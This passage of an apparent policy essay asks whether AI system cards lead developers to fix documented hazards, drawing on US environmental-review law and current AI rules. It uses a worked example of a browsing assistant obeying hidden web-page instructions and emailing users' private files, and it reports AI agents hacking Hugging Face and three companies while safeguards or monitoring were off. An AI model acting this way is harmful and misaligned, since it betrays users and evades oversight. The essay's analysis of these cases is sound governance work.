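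Much of the Astra record is consistent with OpenAI having judged the risk honestly. OpenAI defined the Critical level before testing the model, delayed parts of the work, added safeguards, and argued that defenders would benefit from a model that finds flaws before attackers do. It also held back GPT-6.1, which suggests that its standard can stop a release. However, *Path to Astra* concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk without specifying how much remaining risk would have been too much. Without that threshold, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a fixed standard or adjusted it to fit the launch.

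These explanations can also be true together. A team under pressure from a rival might honestly judge a risk acceptable and find that judgement easier to make because it has been open about the hazard. The evidence for and against such a combination is weak. The record supports the conclusion that competition and outside pressure affected at least some of these decisions, but licensing is so far only a possibility.

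### Why these cases can't give a rate

The table can't show how often documented hazards ship, because it covers releases that journalists and watchdogs wrote about when something unusual happened. A hazard that a developer found, fixed and then mentioned in one line of a card doesn't become a news story.

Publication also makes unfixed hazards easier to count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers find 200 hazards they plan to publish and 200 they plan to keep private. They leave 40 of the first group unfixed and 100 of the second, so

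*p*₁ − *p*₀ = 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30,

and publication goes with many more fixes. All 40 unfixed hazards in the first group appear in system cards. Of the 100 in the second, leaks and users' complaints reveal 5. An observer who collects public cases will find eight times as many unfixed hazards with documentation as without it, and may conclude that documentation makes developers careless when the opposite is true.

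Counting models instead of hazards is also a problem because a developer can handle hazards in the same model differently. The table lists Astra once, as "released", but OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions, greatly strengthened its defences against misuse, and left the monitoring problem under investigation. The release is therefore evidence both that developers fix documented hazards and that they release models before fixing them. Several of the other cases also involve OpenAI within a single year and share many of the same managers and background incidents, so they aren't independent.

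Public cards may also contain little information about what developers do inside the company. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that labs often run new models internally before much safety testing and without the safeguards they use for the public. OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models were running without the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies. A count based on public releases would miss these hazards, even though they harmed outsiders before any launch decision.

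## How can documentation be designed so that a recorded hazard leads to a fix?

A developer has more reason to fix a recorded hazard if leaving it unfixed would have a consequence, such as losing permission to release the model. Under US environmental law, agencies have long written some documents that carry such a consequence and others that don't. Nobody has tested these designs on AI releases, so the agencies' experience is only an analogy, but it gives some idea of which promises are kept.

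### Environmental impact statements

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it carries out, funds or permits a project that would significantly affect the environment. *Environmental Impact Statements in the Mining Industry* (Swenson, 2012) says a typical statement may propose hundreds of mitigation measures. But the Act itself doesn't require anyone to check on them afterwards.

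The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a proposed ski resort in a national forest. A lower court had held that the National Environmental Policy Act obliged federal agencies to mitigate the harm their projects would do. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency must discuss possible mitigation in reasonable detail but doesn't have to adopt any, because the Act prohibits only uninformed decisions. The Court added that the Forest Service could have approved the resort without violating the Act even if it had expected the area to lose its entire herd of mule deer.

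If a system card has no release rule attached, the developer can describe a hazard accurately, discuss possible fixes and still release the model without any of them.

Agencies often promise mitigation anyway, because a promise can save them work. They usually start with a shorter assessment, and if it finds no significant impact, they don't need a full statement. If a project would have a significant impact, the agency can commit to enough mitigation to make the impact insignificant and issue a "mitigated finding of no significant impact". The agency can then skip the full statement even if it never keeps the promise. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) notes that agencies don't always carry out these plans and may not monitor whether the plans worked.

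The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, tried to close this gap with its guidance *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011). It advised agencies to express each commitment as a measurable standard, give it a start date and duration, name the people responsible, and make permits and funding conditional on it. If the money for a measure unexpectedly ran out, the agency was supposed to halt the project until it found more or had assessed the consequences. The Army already treated such commitments as binding on itself, and the Federal Transit Administration makes its grants conditional on them. But the guidance was never legally enforceable, and the council has since withdrawn it, according to its *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies*.

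Swenson found very little research measuring how often agencies and companies carry out the mitigation they promise. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) examined a related question, whether mitigation worked. According to Swenson, all 25 mines in the sample had predicted that they would meet water-quality standards, but 19 broke them at some point, and mitigation failed at 16. An environmental advocacy group published the study, and the researchers had great difficulty getting records, which may have skewed the sample.

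Caltrans, California's transport department, got a much better result when it reviewed its own process for highway projects. On every completed project, the commitments that would still be visible after construction had been carried out. That result doesn't cover commitments that leave no trace, such as stopping work while birds are nesting.

These results are compatible because Caltrans checked whether builders had carried out the measures, while Kuipers and colleagues checked whether the measures protected the water. The highway commitments were also in the construction plans that builders worked from. For an AI developer, adding a filter is like building the fence beside the road. The developer still needs to test whether the filter stops attacks.

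California's environmental law goes further than the federal Act by requiring public agencies to mitigate or avoid significant harm whenever feasible, according to *Perspectives on NEPA*. *Mitigation & NEPA* suggests that even a weaker duty to consider mitigation arguably distorts what applicants propose, which makes the duty's real effect hard to assess. For example, an applicant might start with a needlessly harmful design to have something to concede. An AI developer could similarly leave an easy fix until the review, so a count of hazards fixed during review could overstate what the review achieved.

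### One hazard written up in two ways

Suppose a developer tests an AI assistant that can browse the web and send email. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page, and in 38 of 1,000 tests the assistant obeys them and emails a user's private files to a stranger. The developer could record this in either of the following ways.

| | Plain disclosure | Blocking entry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Attacks worked in 3.8% of tests, down from 7.1% for the previous model | Attacks worked in 38 of 1,000 tests |
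| Limit | None | 1%, set on 2 March, before testing |
| Work remaining | "We have added a filter and continue to work on this issue" | Pass a test in which at most 4 of 1,000 new attacks succeed |
| Owner | None | The head of agent safety |
| Deadline | None | 10 June |
| If the work isn't finished | Release goes ahead | No release without a published waiver |

The release meeting is on 12 June, and a competitor is about to launch a similar product. With the plain disclosure, the head of product asks whether anyone knows of serious problems. The safety lead mentions the email attacks and says they are on page 84 of the card, the rate has nearly halved and there is a new filter. Nobody has tested the filter, because nothing depended on the result. One engineer wants to wait, but she would have to interrupt a launch everyone else expects, and she decides not to. The assistant ships with no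 deadline for the promise to "continue to work on this issue".

The blocking entry requires the owner to test the filter before the meeting, and 11 of 1,000 new attacks succeed. The assistant therefore fails and won't ship unless somebody acts. The head of product can ask the chief executive for a waiver, but the chief executive would have to sign a public explanation of why the company was exceeding its own limit, and she refuses. The team improves the filter. Three weeks later, only 3 of another 1,000 new attacks succeed, so the developer releases the assistant, though later than its competitor.

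If a hazard entry blocks the launch, the executive who wants to launch has to speak up, rather than the engineer who wants a fix. This should help whether the team has become less careful because of licensing, is short of time or thinks a warning is enough. The delay is a real drawback, though, and might not be justified for a mild hazard.

The pass mark is lower than the limit because a model can get lucky in a test. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance of passing is

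P(pass) = Σ C(1000, *k*) *r*ᵏ (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 4,

where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attacks succeed. An assistant exactly at the 1% limit would pass about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. A pass mark of 10 in 1,000 would let the assistant at the limit through more than half the time.

### Limits, owners and defaults

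Setting a limit before testing stops a team from seeing a bad result and then deciding it is acceptable. Psychologists register their methods in advance for the same reason. The best AI example is GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had defined its Critical level for cybersecurity before the tests that led it to pause some work and add safeguards. One case can't show that the definition caused those steps, but the definition did give staff a specific standard to cite.

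Developers can still get around a limit. They can argue about what its words mean, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, so a number and a named test are better than a term such as "reliably". They can also repeat the test until they pass by luck. In the invented example, an assistant at the 1% limit would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts without any improvement. The card should therefore report every attempt, and the developer should allow another one only after a real change to the model or its safeguards.

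A developer can't set a limit in advance for a hazard nobody has thought of. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o. A developer could instead decide in advance who will set the limit when an unexpected hazard appears, and require that person to set it before the team starts work on a fix.

Naming an owner for a hazard keeps people from assuming that someone else is handling it. The Council on Environmental Quality cites a discussion of environmental reviews in which participants said that the people responsible for monitoring mitigation were "rarely identified or easily held accountable". The owner also needs the authority to get engineers' time or stop a launch. Without that authority, the owner will mainly take the blame if the hazard isn't fixed. Winecoff and Bogen list organisational and interpersonal constraints on ethical action among the obstacles to useful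 AI documentation.

Researchers have found that documentation often fits poorly into people's daily work. This is a reason to keep hazard entries in the system engineers already use to approve releases, and to generate the card's hazard section from those entries. An unresolved entry would then block the release automatically, as a failed software test can.

Making "no release" the default matters most when people are busy or reluctant to object, because the model stays unreleased if nobody acts. The closest evidence comes from environmental permits and grants that depend on mitigation, but it supports the idea only indirectly because nobody has compared similar projects with and without the condition. The default is a formality if executives grant every waiver, so each card should report how many waivers the developer requested and how many it granted.

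A team can also avoid the default by downgrading the hazard. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team classed the hot-air pipe as "tolerable", and a developer could move an awkward entry into a category that doesn't block release. Someone outside the launch team should assign the severity, and the card should show any later change and the reason. Reserving the block for serious hazards would also make the rule easier to keep, because staff would soon treat waivers as routine if a spelling error could stop a launch.

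### Who reads the document, and when?

Outsiders can influence a fix only if they hear about the hazard while the developer can still delay the release. Early publication might also lead a developer to fix more hazards before publishing. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it when they could.

Environmental agencies have used a similar waiting period. The regulations behind the 2011 guidance sometimes required them to publish a finding of no significant impact for 30 days before making it final. OpenAI also published its conclusion about Astra's safeguards in advance, but only two days before the launch. Researchers didn't have enough time to test the conclusion, although journalists had time to report it.

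A waiting period has drawbacks. A detailed entry could teach attackers how to exploit a hazard, and competitors would learn about the model before its release. The public also couldn't test the model, because it wouldn't have access yet. A developer could publish the hazard, the limit and the test result while giving the dangerous details only to outside evaluators. It should also have to answer serious objections in writing before the release meeting, because otherwise it could ignore them and wait out the 30 days.

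The US government's early-review process is not public. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets officials vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy groups later asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. Confidential reviewers can look at details that would be dangerous to publish. But while the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether a serious finding would delay a release.

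Having someone who didn't write the card decide on the release is a more limited safeguard. She has less reason to feel credit for the card's candour, but its thoroughness may still reassure her, as Kaiser's experiment with managers suggests. To counter this, she should see the open hazards before the summary and look at the raw results for the worst of them. She should also speak to the people who found them, since it is harder to approve a release after hearing a tester say that a failure is still unexplained.

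The person who makes the decision should also have no bonus that depends on the launch date. The 2011 environmental guidance similarly recommended that outside experts have no financial interest in carrying out the mitigation they advised on. Executives at an AI developer can't be fully independent in this way because they usually own shares in the company.

Outside reviewers can be more independent. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite aviation software, whose developers must document their work throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it. They want AI developers to record how they trade off risk and benefit, and why. A reviewer could then compare the reasons recorded at the time with the ones in the card.

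Reviewers add little if they don't look closely. QinetiQ, for example, approved the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer. To guard against leniency, a regulator could assign the reviewer, and the reviewer could publish the verdict directly. The reviewer should also rerun some of the tests, because checking the card against the developer's own records can't reveal a hazard that the developer missed.

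### Old hazards in new cards

Developers usually write a new card for each model, so a hazard can disappear from public view without anyone fixing it. To prevent this, developers could begin each card by listing every serious hazard from the last one and marking it as fixed, open, worse or no longer relevant. For each hazard marked as fixed, they should also state what changed and how the new model performed on the old test.

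The best support for this comes from the mines, where measures that looked adequate on paper didn't protect the water. It helps to keep the records as work proceeds because, according to Winecoff and Bogen, people may find it very difficult to reconstruct the development process later.

A status report should also give the age of each open hazard. Suppose a developer starts the year with 10 open hazards, fixes 8 and finds 9 more. It can truthfully say that it fixed 80% of the hazards it started with, but it now has 11 open, up from 10. If the two old ones are also the most dangerous, readers most need to know how long those two have been open.

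However, comparisons between models can mislead. A new model may pass an old test because the test leaked into its training data, and a hazard may change form when a chatbot becomes an agent, so the developer should combine the old test with new versions of it. Long status reports could also become the safety clutter that Rae and Provan's group described, so reviewers need a way to close entries permanently.

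Changing the wording is the easiest option, but it has the weakest evidence. If Mullen and Monin are right that thinking about accomplishments favours licensing, a card should put the remaining work before the progress. Instead of "the filter reduced successful attacks by 71%", developers could write "Attacks still succeed in 1.1% of tests. The agent safety team must get this below 1% before release."

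Haddon-Cave had a similar aim with his "risk cases". But staff may feel just as satisfied after writing a stern sentence as a cheerful one. The wording could still help because a reader can check the following year whether the developer did what it said it had to do.

### Do current rules require a fix?

Several laws, agreements and company policies now direct developers to assess and document hazards, but they differ in whether anyone must fix a hazard once it is documented.

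| Rule | Must the developer fix a recorded hazard? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if its own framework requires it | The state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only if its own framework requires it | The state, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable under criteria the developer sets | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
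| White House Accord | Yes, but with no deadline for the fix | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, for severe risks at the High or Critical level | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Not in general, but it must explain why the benefits justify the risks | Anthropic's leadership, with some oversight by its board and trust |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Yes, for models that reach a critical capability level | Google's own governance bodies |

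SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns a developer's published promises into legal duties. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune*. A promise to "consider" a risk binds a developer much less than a promise not to release a model above a stated limit. A developer can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. The law would be stronger if a revision couldn't apply to a model the developer had already tested.

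The fines are small for the companies involved. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may worry them more. Frameworks can also be ambiguous, as the dispute over Astra's missing loss-of-control rating showed.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have worked like a blocking entry, though its limit was vague. Negotiations with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

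The EU's rules come closest to a legal block on release. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks (large-scale harms that could spread across society). Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they would accept, not to go ahead when a risk is unacceptable, and to use independent evaluators in most cases. But they write their own criteria, so a lenient developer could accept a risk that a stricter one would have to fix.

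The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, is unusual in calling directly for fixes. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for an internal team to check that the company fixes the problems it identifies, and for an independent board committee to make sure it does. It also calls for an outside auditor to assess whether the company's controls work.

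The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could meet every date set so far without fixing any hazards.

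The developers' own policies are more specific about dangerous capabilities, but each company interprets its own. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, which resembles the status report above, but it calls these public goals, not hard commitments. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a critical capability level, but the company itself judges whether the case is adequate.

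Voluntary rules may still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues point out that US judges decide negligence by asking what was reasonable, not just what was common. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio fell short of this standard, even though most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A card that describes a serious hazard and a cheap fix the developer didn't use could help an injured person make the same argument.

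### Would developers look less hard?

The main objection to binding documents is that they put the developers who find the most hazards at a disadvantage. A developer that tests thoroughly and writes precisely might have to delay its model, while a careless competitor with vague documentation could launch on time.

To see how this could happen, suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a hazard that would otherwise cost the developer $30 million. If the developer can choose its own repair, it can avoid that loss for $10 million. Testing then costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = $3 million on average and saves 0.2 × 30 = $6 million, so it is worthwhile. Now suppose any recorded hazard blocks release until the developer makes a more thorough repair, and the repair and delay together cost $50 million. Testing now costs 1 + 0.2 × 50 = $11 million on average and still saves only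 $6 million, so a developer that cares only about money will skip the test.

The harm to other people could be far greater than $30 million, so the thorough repair may still be best for society. But a rule that discourages the test won't lead to that repair.

Some evidence suggests that organisations behave this way. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The problems persisted while companies formally complied with the rules. Anthropic's policy also became less binding in 2026. The objection would lead us to expect this once a company's own promises can delay its launches, but competition could explain the change equally well.

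The most direct solution is for a regulator to require tests and specify which hazards they must cover and how, so that developers no longer benefit from ignorance. In the example, testing costs the developer $5 million on average, so the expected penalty for skipping the test has to be higher than that. Fixed tests also go out of date quickly and encourage developers to train for them, so the regulator would need to keep some tests secret and replace them often.

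Outside evaluators can search for hazards that no standard test covers. If they can record a blocking hazard, a developer gains less by not looking, because the evaluators may find the problem closer to launch, when a delay is more disruptive. Evaluators could also reject an entry that is too vague to test. They would need enough time with the model and its safeguards, and protection from losing future work if they report bad news.

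Developers and their staff also need protection when they report hazards candidly. Regulators could penalize hiding a hazard much more heavily than having one, and give developers reasonable time to fix problems they report early. SB 53 already protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Managers could also reward staff for finding serious hazards, even when doing so delays a launch.

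Kierans and colleagues would go further and limit the liability of developers that earn a safety certificate. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A cap could persuade developers to accept audits and keep honest records. But a developer that won't have to pay in full for the worst outcomes has less reason to prevent them. So a developer should lose the cap if it releases a model with a hazard that its own rules required it to fix.
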